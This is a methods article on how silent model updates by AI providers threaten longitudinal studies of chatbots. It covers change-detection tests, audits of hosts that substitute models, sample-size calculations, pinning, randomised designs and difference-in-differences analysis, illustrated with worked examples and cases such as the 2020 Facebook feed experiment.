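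Low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 commercial endpoints hourly. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 replies and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a 12-week study of one typical endpoint would have about an 18% chance of including at least one suspected change.

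Nobody outside the companies knows when the systems really changed, so outsiders cannot count the false alarms or misses in these field results. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers. Fireworks and xAI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 detected changes looks superficial, because the spelling of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

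The absence of detected changes at OpenAI seems inconsistent with the unstable fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis found. But the two studies covered different periods and measured different things, and a rule that requires a shift of 12 standard deviations misses smaller ones. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that OpenAI often changes the configuration behind its API names without changing the probabilities much. The result is mildly reassuring for someone who pins a model in OpenAI's API, but it isn't evidence about ChatGPT.

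### Border inputs

When an API returns only text, a team can still detect small changes in the model by choosing its inputs well. Chauvin and colleagues look for border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the reply. At a very low temperature, even a slight change in the model can sharply shift how often each of the two tokens is returned.

The mathematics is short if only two tokens matter. Let *d* be the difference between their scores. The first token then has probability

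$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

at temperature *T*. Suppose an update shifts *d* by a small amount *δ*. The squared signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much evidence of the shift one reply provides, is

$$\text{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, *p* is ½, so the ratio is *δ*²/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If there is any gap between the tokens, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. A low temperature therefore makes border inputs extremely sensitive and nearly all other inputs useless. For example, if an update moves two tied tokens 0.02 apart, the probability of the favoured one rises from 50% to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, to 55% at 0.1 and to 88% at 0.01.

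Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur. In practice they are common, probably thanks to rounding and small fluctuations in the scores. The procedure exploits this:

1. Send many very short inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each, and record how often each token appears.
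3. At every later check, send each of the five three more times and compare the frequencies. After a change, one token has usually taken over completely.

On altered versions of nine open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a name with an exact version number, to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Most of the other changes have no such confirmation. The endpoints were among the cheaper ones on the market, so these results may not apply to the leading models that most chatbot studies examine.

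After the system changes, the team also has to search for new border inputs, because the old ones are probably no longer borderline. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by using the same ordinary prompts for every model. Each check takes 800 requests for a few tokens each. The method converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures the distance between the two batches of replies, and applies a permutation test.

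In their validation, the researchers changed a model on their own server while the monitor ran. The monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compression at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The experiment had too few trials to estimate statistical power reliably, but it illustrates how much detection depends on the kind of change. In December 2025, the monitor also flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

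### When the weights are public

All these comparisons need replies collected before the change, and they cannot show that the system was the advertised one to begin with. If the study uses an open-weight model through a commercial host, the team can check this by running the published weights itself and comparing the replies with the host's.

Zhu and colleagues do so by comparing ranks. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, they take one reply from the host and 100 from their own copy of the model. They score each reply by how far down the model's list of candidates its tokens tend to come, then note where the host's reply ranks among the 100 local ones. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and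 each goes to the host only once, a dishonest host would find it hard to recognise the audit and serve the right model only while it lasts.

The method very reliably detected hidden prompts that switch off a model's safety training, and it detected compression to 4 bits per weight moderately well. Both it and the rival tests could barely detect compression to 8 bits in two of three models. A change that small might not affect a study of agreement with false statements, but the team would have to measure the effect to be sure.

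Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest hosts run the same weights in different ways. These hosts set their own temperatures, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without saying so. A test that compares a host with a single reference may therefore wrongly flag an honest one. *API-TAIL* proposes a three-step remedy.

First, they compute how surprising each reply is under the published model. A token's surprisal *s<sub>t</sub>* is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the model also implies an expected surprisal *H<sub>t</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>t</sub>*² at each position. The score for the whole reply is

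$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Next, they choose the temperature *T* at which the batch's average score is closest to zero. This removes most of the differences between honest hosts, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together. Finally, they count the replies that still score above 3. A host that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model will have too many of these. They set the threshold by running the published model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient result.

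The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Each audit cost under 16 cents, not counting a few minutes on a graphics processor. But the audit caught the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, at most 7% of the time when that release was served from its developer's own platform and wrote long replies. Many ordinary updates also replace one release with another from the same family, so the audit may miss them.

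Under the same lenient calibration, adapted versions of the rank test and of model equality testing had no power against the main substitutes at 10%. This weakness matters less for a team that follows one system over time, because the team compares the system with its own past and doesn't have to allow for every way an honest host might run the model. The team would want to know, for example, if the host started penalising repetition in week 7. A simple before-and-after test is the better choice for detecting such changes, while API-TAIL is better for deciding whether a host is serving the right model.

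### How many replies, and how often

The most sensitive test is not always the most relevant one. The team in the running example cares about agreement with false statements, so it should also track that rate directly on a fixed set of statements. For this it needs many more replies than most people would guess. To detect a change from rate *p*<sub>1</sub> to rate *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of independent replies required in each period is approximately

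$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The value of *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power. The last column of the table is for a team that tests 12 times and corrects for it.

| Change in rate of agreement | Replies per period, one test at 5% | Replies per period, 12 tests at 0.42% |
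|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 510 |
| 30% to 40% | 355 | 625 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,375 | 2,400 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 11,400 |

The update in week 7 raised agreement from 20% to 30%, so the team needed about 290 replies from before the update and 290 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. If another update raises the rate from 30% to 40%, the team will need about 355 from each period, because rates closer to 50% vary more by chance. Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many replies.

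With 100 replies in each batch, comparing week 7 with a single earlier week would detect the rise about 37% of the time. Comparing week 7 with all 600 replies from weeks 1 to 6 would increase that to about 60%, provided those six weeks were uniform. Both figures assume independent replies. Under sticky routing like Claude's in 2025, they would be too optimistic, and a permutation test that shuffles replies individually would produce p-values that are too small.

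Testing often finds an update sooner but increases the number of false alarms. Suppose the team collects a baseline before week 1 and runs a test at the 5% level every week. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

The true figure is somewhat lower if every test uses the same baseline, because the errors then tend to coincide. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 12 weekly tests then needs a p-value below about 0.0042, and the overall risk is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The last column of the table shows the drawback of this stricter threshold. Hourly testing makes the problem far worse. The monitoring of 189 endpoints involved roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000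 false alarms, which helps explain the threshold of 12 standard deviations.

Bonferroni also requires the team to fix the number of tests in advance. A method called testing by betting removes that restriction, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies it to this problem. In this method, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the system has changed. If it has not, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every reply and raise the alarm when the wealth reaches $20, with a risk of a false alarm of at most 5% over the whole study.

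Suppose the rate of agreement is known to be 30% and the team bets on a rise to 40%. Each reply that agrees multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, and each reply that disagrees multiplies it by 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. If the rate has risen to 40%, the wealth will reach 20 after about 135 replies on average. Most of the reduction from 355 comes from treating the old rate as known. A team that has only estimated it from a few hundred replies must allow for that uncertainty and will need more replies. Leshin and colleagues use a related method to combine the p-values from successive checks, and start again from a new baseline after each alarm.

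Every method of detecting change involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as the choice of a statistic *W<sub>t</sub>* and a threshold *b*, with an alarm at the first time *t* when *W<sub>t</sub>* exceeds *b*. Raising *b* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The simplest version of the theory assumes a single abrupt change between two fixed distributions, whereas a provider may release an update to 5% of users on Monday and to everyone by Friday. For a 12-week study, it seems sensible to run a small, sensitive test every day to identify when any change occurred, and a larger test of the study's own measure every week to see whether the change matters. The baseline should span at least a full week, because server load varies with the hour and the day.

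### Where the tests fall short

The first obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek offered log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic offered none. Access can also disappear during a study. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This made the one-token method more expensive on OpenRouter.

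Border inputs require only text output, and Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 76% of 131 endpoints without paying for any reasoning. Border inputs are harder to find for models that reason before they answer, because the first token of the visible reply follows a long stretch of reasoning that varies between requests. When an endpoint returned the reasoning, the researchers used its first word instead, but this costs more per request and raised the share of endpoints only to 78%. The method failed completely on two endpoints where the reasoning was hidden.

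A chat app is even harder to check because it normally returns no log-probabilities and has no temperature setting. The team can only compare the text of the replies, which it may have to collect by hand. An account that has sent the same 50 statements every week may also get different replies because the app has stored them in its memory. The team should use fresh accounts or switch memory off, start a new conversation for each prompt, and keep the price plan and country the same.

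Testing the API instead is easier, but it may miss changes to the product, as it would have with Claude Code in spring 2026. Even prompts sent through the app can miss an update because of routing. For example, a reference prompt about the Great Wall will never reach a model reserved for conversations about acute distress. Reference prompts should therefore include examples of each kind of conversation being studied.

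Even with good access, a monitor that detects no change is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. An update that affects few requests is hard to detect. When 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers, a batch of 355 replies would have contained about three affected ones. A check on the first token will miss a change that only makes replies shorter. A provider could also recognise reference prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which the provider tunes a new system to give the old replies to the tests it expects, and no number of such queries would reveal the difference. They suggest cryptographic attestation as one remedy, in which the provider's infrastructure proves which configuration it is running, but this would need the provider's cooperation. For most academic studies, deliberate deception is probably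 a much smaller risk than an ordinary update that the researchers didn't think to test for.

A team can't tell from an alarm alone what changed or how much the change matters. New weights, a new system prompt and a new type of chip can all produce the same p-value. Some endpoints change constantly. In November 2025, nearly every check that Leshin and colleagues made of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model on its developer's own service showed no change. Statistical distance is also only a rough guide to practical effect. When Gao and colleagues compared the distances between versions with differences in their accuracy on programming tasks, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy. The reply to "x" may therefore shift without any change in how often the model agrees with false statements, so a team that finds a shift still has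 to measure the rate of agreement before and after it.

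## Designing the study so that an update does not ruin it

How much the team can still learn once it knows about an update depends on choices it made before week 1. Suppose it also wants to test whether users can reduce the system's agreement with false statements by adding the line "Check this before you agree with me" to their messages. The team collects replies without the line in weeks 1 to 6 and with it in weeks 7 to 12. The line lowers agreement by 8 percentage points, but the update in week 7 raises it by 10. The team sees agreement rise from 20% to 22% and concludes that the line doesn't work. A more sensitive test for updates would not fix this design, because the team has no replies from the new version without the line.

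### Keeping the system still

Pinning a model snapshot keeps the weights the same at no extra cost per request. It usually requires using the API, so the team gives up the app's memory, tools and hidden instructions. The snapshot should stay available well after data collection ends, since a reviewer may ask for an extra condition months later.

A study team should fix everything it controls, including the system prompt, the temperature and the tools. Teams often pin the weights and wrongly assume that nothing else will change. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about trials that measure how access to AI changes what people can do. While planning a cybersecurity study, one practitioner noticed that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse far more requests. The earlier snapshot was no longer available.

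Updates to the model that scores the replies are easy to overlook. If a second model judges whether each reply agrees with the false statement, and its provider updates it in week 7, the measured rate of agreement can jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. It is probably safest to save every reply and score them all at the end, in random order, with one version of the scorer.

Researchers who need something closer to a real product can build their own app. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built one to test whether a chatbot could covertly change people's minds about universal basic income. It had web search, voice input and personal settings that users could import from other assistants, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 through Amazon's cloud. The researchers wrote the system prompt and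 did not edit the persuasion instruction after treatment began on 5 August 2026. Changes to ChatGPT or the Claude app could not reach users through this platform.

That control was expensive. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit 3,160 participants, whom they paid for each week of regular use. They had less control over the models than over the app. They name both models in their description of the platform but give no dated snapshots and mention no checks for drift. In their pilot, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.56 with DeepSeek, so the choice of model could matter a good deal. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, deleted closing paragraphs that brought up basic income in a forced way, so an update to it would also have changed what participants read.

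A pinned study can end up describing a version of the product that nobody uses any more. Harrison and colleagues point out that an estimate can remain valid for the version studied while becoming less and less informative about the current one. An unpinned study has the same problem, because results from January to March describe the mixture of versions that people used in those months, and that mixture is also gone by the time anyone reads about it. Compared with an unpinned study, pinning gives up only the match with what users had during the study. That loss is serious for a claim about the service but small for a claim about how a particular model responds to the added line.

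A team can also measure how much the objection matters by running the main experiment on a pinned snapshot and repeating a small part of it on the live product at the beginning, middle and end of the study. Detecting an 8-point effect at rates like these, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 470 replies with the line and 470 without it. If the line lowers agreement by similar amounts each time, the age of the snapshot is not much of a worry. If the effect is 8 points on the snapshot and close to zero on the newest version, the main result is already out of date.

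### An open-weight model in parallel

If the study has to follow the live product, the team can use a stored open-weight model as a fixed comparison. Each week, the team sends it the same false statements it sends the commercial assistant and scores both sets of replies in the same way. Suppose the assistant's rate rises from 20% to 30% while the stored model's stays at 18%. Harder statements or a change in scoring are then unlikely to explain the rise. If the stored model's rate instead rises from 18% to 26%, harder statements or a change in scoring probably explain most of the assistant's rise. This assumes that harder statements affect both models about equally, which the team can check before week 1 by sending both models easy and hard sets.

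The parallel model requires some hardware and staff time, and it is no substitute for the product. Since commercial hosts sometimes change what they serve, the team should download the weights, record a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) and run the model on its own machine or one it rents directly. Even then, part of the setup may change. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that the physical graphics processor changed during its experiments. A recheck specified in advance for that event found no difference.

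### What randomisation protects

The added line would have survived the update if the team had tested it against a concurrent control. For every conversation, from week 1 to week 12, a random draw decides whether the message includes the line:

| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | All 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| With the line | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Reduction | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |

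Randomisation makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, including in ways that nobody measured. An update, a false rumour or a school holiday that affects both groups equally does not change the difference between them.

Even in a randomised trial, an update can change the effect of the treatment. Suppose the line has little effect on the new version, so that agreement falls only from 30% to 28%. The reduction is then 8 points in the first half and 2 in the second, and the trial's overall estimate is 5. The comparison is still fair, but 5 points is not the effect in either version. It is an average weighted by how much of the study each version covered, like the 12-week rate of agreement.

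The protection also requires a steady ratio between the groups. Suppose enthusiasm for the line grows, so that 30% of the conversations with it fall in the first half of the study and 70% in the second, with the reverse for the control group. The average is 19% with the line (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 22) and 23% without it (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30). The 8-point effect appears to be 4 points, even though every conversation was assigned at random. Randomising in a fixed ratio within each day or week prevents this. Using a control group from last term is a more extreme form of the same mistake.

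In many trials only the treated group uses the system, for example when some pupils get an AI tutor and others revise without it. An update then changes the treatment. Paskov and colleagues accept that such a trial can still be internally valid if the update reaches all treated participants together, but they are more worried about participants having different versions at the same time. That seems too strict if versions are assigned at random, since the trial then estimates the average effect across versions. The danger is greater when the version depends on the person. When ChatGPT moves people who reach their limit to a smaller model, for example, the heaviest users spend part of their time with a weaker assistant. A finding that heavy use brought little benefit could reflect that switch.

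Updates can also affect the control group, whose members may start using a newly released public model or refuse to go without one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in its trials of software developers. In early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks from 16 experienced developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR let the developers choose their tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result applies to access to the tools available at the time. The developers did both kinds of task over the same period, which kept new releases from biasing the comparison.

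METR began a larger round in August 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Random assignment still protected the comparison among the tasks that developers submitted, but better tools had changed which tasks they submitted.

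### The 2020 Facebook feed experiment

The best-known dispute about a product that changed during a trial concerns a Facebook experiment, one of several that Facebook's owner, Meta, worked on with academics before the 2020 US election. The experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers randomly split about 23,000 consenting users into two groups. One group kept the normal feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, while the other saw the newest posts first.

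People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more political content. The share of their feed from untrustworthy sources was about two-thirds higher. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not measurably differ from the other group's. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, at least compared with having no algorithm.

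Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged that reading in *Science* in September 2024. After the vote on 3 November, while the experiment was running, Meta had made a series of temporary emergency changes to the feed to slow the spread of false claims about electoral fraud. Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes in their report. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of misinformation in the ordinary feed fell by about a quarter. For a little over half of the study, the control group therefore had a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and readers could easily mistake it for the normal one.

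Guess and colleagues replied that the comparison was valid for the period they had studied, and that they had already warned in their paper that a different period or algorithm might give different results.

Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different quantities. The random split was sound, and nobody showed that it had failed, but the emergency changes meant that "the algorithm" being tested was not Facebook's usual one. As a rough calculation, suppose those changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by a quarter throughout the experiment and did nothing to the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed would have contained about 25% more such content than the ranked one (1.67 × 0.75 ≈ 1.25), instead of 67% more. The real correction is probably smaller, since the changes covered only part of the period. On these figures, the direction of the result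 holds, but its size is a poor guide to Facebook in an ordinary month.

The update here reached only the control group. Researchers tend to treat the usual product as fixed, so they may keep careful records of the treatment and none of the control. A plan to report the weeks before and after the election separately would have exposed the problem early, provided that Meta told its partners what it was changing and when.

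Trials of online products had treatments that changed during the study before chatbots were common, though language models have made the problem more frequent. Paskov and colleagues rate nine difficulties in AI trials by how specific they are to language models, and they give only this one the top rating, for problems with little or no precedent. The Facebook case suggests that this rating is too high.

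### Old and new versions side by side

When a provider offers the old and new versions at the same time, the team can randomise between them and measure the effect of the update directly. In the example, about 290 replies from each version would again be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two GPT-4o versions in one experiment. The same kinds of participants talked to both in the same weeks, so a change in the news could not explain the gap in persuasiveness.

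The team can randomise either people or sessions to the old or new version. Randomising sessions gives more data for the same money and suits questions about the system's replies. Learning, trust and beliefs carry over from one session to the next, so to study them it is better to keep each person on one version. Both versions may be available only briefly, and a team that waits until the update to apply for ethical approval or write the software will probably miss that period. The team should therefore have the comparison ready before week 1.

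Providers often release a new version of an app in stages. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called these phased roll-outs an underused opportunity, since companies can't give a new product to everybody at once and could coordinate the order with academics at little cost. The order has to be unrelated to users' characteristics, as it would be if the company chose users at random or by server capacity. The release of GPT-6 in ChatGPT didn't meet this condition, because the model users got depended on their plan, and people who pay for an assistant differ from people who don't. Researchers also need to know who had which version on which day, and usually only the company has that record.

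If the old version disappears at once, alternating the conditions in short blocks limits the distortion. Suppose the team divides the 12 weeks into 42 pairs of days and, in each pair, randomly assigns one day to messages with the added line and the other to messages without it. A sudden update can fall between the two days of at most one pair. If it does, it distorts that pair's difference by 10 points and the average of all 42 by about a quarter of a point. In the original plan, with one condition in each half of the study, the same update distorted the result by the full 10 points.

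The blocks can be far shorter when requests are automated. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports an experiment on whether extra context in the prompt improves automatic transcripts of oral-history recordings. The three conditions ran one after another for each piece of audio, typically within about 90 seconds. Drift on the provider's side could affect the comparison only if it occurred repeatedly within these short intervals.

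The paper also acknowledges two weaknesses in the experiment. The conditions always ran in the same order, so anything that systematically favoured the last request would have looked like a benefit of context. Randomising the order would have required no extra work. The software also did not save the version identifiers that the providers returned, even though the model names were aliases. As a result, nobody can say exactly which versions the findings apply to, although the comparison between conditions is well protected.

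Short blocks don't work when an effect outlasts its block. A pupil who learns on Monday to check the assistant's claims will still check them on Tuesday, when she is supposed to be in the other condition. Separate groups of people are better for such outcomes, though they require a larger sample.

### Shorter studies

A shorter study gives the provider less time to change something. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues found on commercial API endpoints, cutting a study from 12 weeks to four lowers the chance of at least one suspected change from about 18% to about 6%. The gain would be much smaller for the ChatGPT app. In the calendar for early 2026, the longest gap between listed changes was 18 days, so no four-week study in that period could have avoided them all.

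Shortening a study also removes some of the effects researchers want to study. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several that one-off sessions miss. Early excitement about a tool fades, users learn what it is good at, and some adapt it to purposes its makers never intended or stop using it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of something more serious. Researchers can't tell the two apart in a study that lasts an afternoon.

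The persuasion experiment shows how much a study's length can matter. Five weeks into treatment, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the participants it was supposed to persuade. If Velez and colleagues had stopped then to reduce the risk of an update, most of the treated group would never have encountered the instruction being tested.

The repeated short trials that Harrison and colleagues propose offer some of both. Their software randomised the pupils, checked the data and produced a report for each class, so teachers could run a trial without statistical training. Each trial gives a provisional result, and the next one checks whether it recurs with new pupils and a newer version. This design suits outcomes that appear within weeks, such as scores on a topic test. Short trials can't reveal an effect that takes six months to develop, however often the team repeats them.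 Repetition is also harder than it sounds, because every new version needs new participants and, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, a team can't simply rerun a trial with people as it would a benchmark.

### What the trial guidelines say

Medical researchers have had rules for AI trials since 2020. CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers protocols, the plans written beforehand. Both extend older checklists and require researchers to state which version of the algorithm they use. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), SPIRIT-AI also calls for a plan for handling model updates, but both documents assume that the intervention otherwise stays the same. That assumption fits an X-ray-reading program that its maker has frozen for regulatory approval, but it fits a chatbot poorly. The group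 behind CONSORT-AI discussed systems that keep learning while in use but left them for a later revision.

The 2026 document is meant to fill such gaps for trials of general-purpose AI. Its discussion of internal validity names pinning as one of the design choices that protect a trial, and its catalogue of threats has an entry on "model version drift", with the example of a model that a provider silently updates behind an API. It also tells authors to disclose the model, version, settings and prompts. None of its 33 numbered guidelines is devoted to pinning, however, and several deal with updates only as one item in a longer list:

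- Guideline 18 prohibits changes to the outcome measures during a study. If a change is unavoidable, researchers should report both the original and the revised analysis.
- Guideline 24 requires them to write down beforehand how the study might plausibly fail and how they would detect it.
- Guideline 29 includes changes to the AI system during the study among the things to examine in sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result holds under different assumptions.
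- Guideline 32 calls for live monitoring, with thresholds set in advance for reviewing the study, pausing recruitment or stopping. Its list of things to watch includes drop-out and exposure to the treatment, but not the version of the model.

A team could easily add the model's identifiers and the results of its reference prompts to the monitoring in guideline 32. According to the document, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed for the effect itself, and the same is true of model versions. If an update splits a study in half, the effect estimated from each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the overall estimate. To detect an 8-point difference between the line's effects on the two versions, the team would need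 about 1,900 replies with the line and 1,900 without it, which few teams will have unless they plan for them.

According to the guidelines themselves, nobody has yet piloted them or checked whether following them makes studies better.

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues would give providers more of the responsibility. They want guarantees that a version will stay fixed for the length of a study, identifiers that cover the configuration of the whole system as well as the model, and secure research environments where outsiders can use old snapshots. These measures would solve more of the problem than anything a research team can do alone. But only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence of what providers would agree to.

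### Deciding in advance what to do

If the model is updated mid-study, the team must choose whether to carry on, pause, split the data or start again. It should set the rules for this choice before week 1, for the same reason that it fixes its estimand then.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* set the strictest rules. Its preregistration, the public plan filed before the results, allowed a change only if the requests, the scoring and the order of calls stayed exactly the same. Even then, the researchers had to write a note and do a dry run that reproduced the recorded checksums. Any other change required a new registration. The rules had some practical use when a file listing excluded items was missing from one machine. An automatic check stopped the work before anyone had read the results, and the researchers restored the file, verified it and repeated the check.

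Researchers studying a commercial assistant can't forbid changes, because the provider makes them. They may also have good reasons to make some themselves. When Velez and colleagues saw how few participants their chatbot had reached, they added an economics story to the app's daily digest on 9 September and suggested conversation topics about the economy on 16 September. Exposure in the treated group rose from a third to 60%, which the researchers estimated would have taken 11 more weeks without these features. The paper lists the change first among six departures from the registered plan. Both features were identical in every group, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the small effect it found (0.034 standard deviations) is for an app that steered people towards the economy during the last three weeks.

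For the example study, a page of rules would probably be enough. The team treats the model as updated if the provider announces a change or a weekly test crosses a preset threshold. Within two days, the team sends its full set of statements to the new version, and to the old one if the API still offers it. Random assignment continues in the same ratio. The person who decides whether to continue the study sees the test alarms and the provider's notices but no results by group. The main result remains the average over all 12 weeks, and separate figures for each version are a secondary result. The team stops early only for reasons it listed in advance, such as the new version refusing to discuss a large share of the statements. If an update arrives in the last week and the sample has already reached its planned size, the team sets the end of data collection at the day before the update.

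## Analysing data that span an update

Suppose the team tests advice to users instead of an added line. For six weeks, the assistant agrees with 30% of participants' false statements. At the start of week 7, the team advises a randomly chosen half of the participants to ask the assistant for criticism, and the provider releases its update on the same day. Over the next six weeks, the assistant agrees with 18% of the advised participants' false statements, a fall of 12 percentage points. Agreement also falls among the participants who got no advice, from 30% to 22%, so a before-and-after comparison of the advised participants would overstate the effect of the advice.

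### Subtracting the control group's change

| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised from week 7 | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| No advice | 30% | 22% | −8 points |

A method called difference-in-differences treats the control group's change as an estimate of what would have happened to the advised group anyway, and subtracts it:

$$(18 - 30) - (22 - 30) = -4$$

Under the new version, the advice therefore lowered agreement by 4 points, a third of the naive figure. Nobody received the advice under the old version, so the data provide no estimate of its effect there.

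The estimate is right only if agreement would have fallen by the same 8 points in both groups without the advice. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and they usually check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier periods. That check is of limited use here, because two groups can follow the same trend for six weeks and still respond differently to an update. This could happen if most of the advised participants pay for the product and paying users get a larger model. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely, but a team that let people volunteer for the advice would have to compare the groups' plans, models and topics. The estimate also depends on the advice not spreading to the control group, nobody acting on it before week 7, and dropout not changing the groups in different ways.

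If the groups start at different levels, the estimated effect of the advice also depends on how the update works. Suppose the advised participants had gone from 40% to 28%, with the control group as before. If the update lowers everybody's rate by 8 points, they would have reached 32% without the advice, so its effect is 4 points. If the update lowers everybody's rate by the same proportion (8/30, or 27%), they would have reached 29.3%, and the effect is only 1.3 points. The first six weeks of data cannot show which is right.

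With random assignment, the team could also ignore the first six weeks and compare 18% with 22%. Subtracting the baseline can make the estimate less precise, because the baseline has its own sampling error. If all replies are independent, detecting a 4-point effect with 80% power takes about 1,570 replies per group in the direct comparison, but about 3,600 per group in each period for difference-in-differences. The baseline is useful when the groups weren't randomised, or when the same people and statements appear in both periods and the team can compare each with itself.

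An update can also change what people type. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become habitual by their last sessions with the old model, but it varied much more in their first sessions with the new one, about as much as when people first explore a chatbot. Suppose that, both before and after an update, an assistant agrees with 10% of false statements about familiar subjects and 40% about obscure ones. If obscure subjects rise from half of the statements to 70% because users trust the new version with harder questions, overall agreement rises from 25% to 31%. This 6-point rise is part of the update's effect on the service, but to make a claim about the model, the team should compare the versions on the same mix of statements.

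### Why one pooled effect can mislead

Now suppose the team had given the advice to a random half of participants from week 1, and that it lowers agreement by 10 points under the old version and 2 under the new. If 70% of the data come from the old version, the pooled effect is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$$

If only 30% do, it is 4.4. Two teams that started a few weeks apart could publish these two figures and appear to disagree, even though both measured the same two effects correctly. Readers might look for the reason in the participants or the wording of the advice. The figure of 2 would be more useful to a school deciding now whether to give its pupils the advice.

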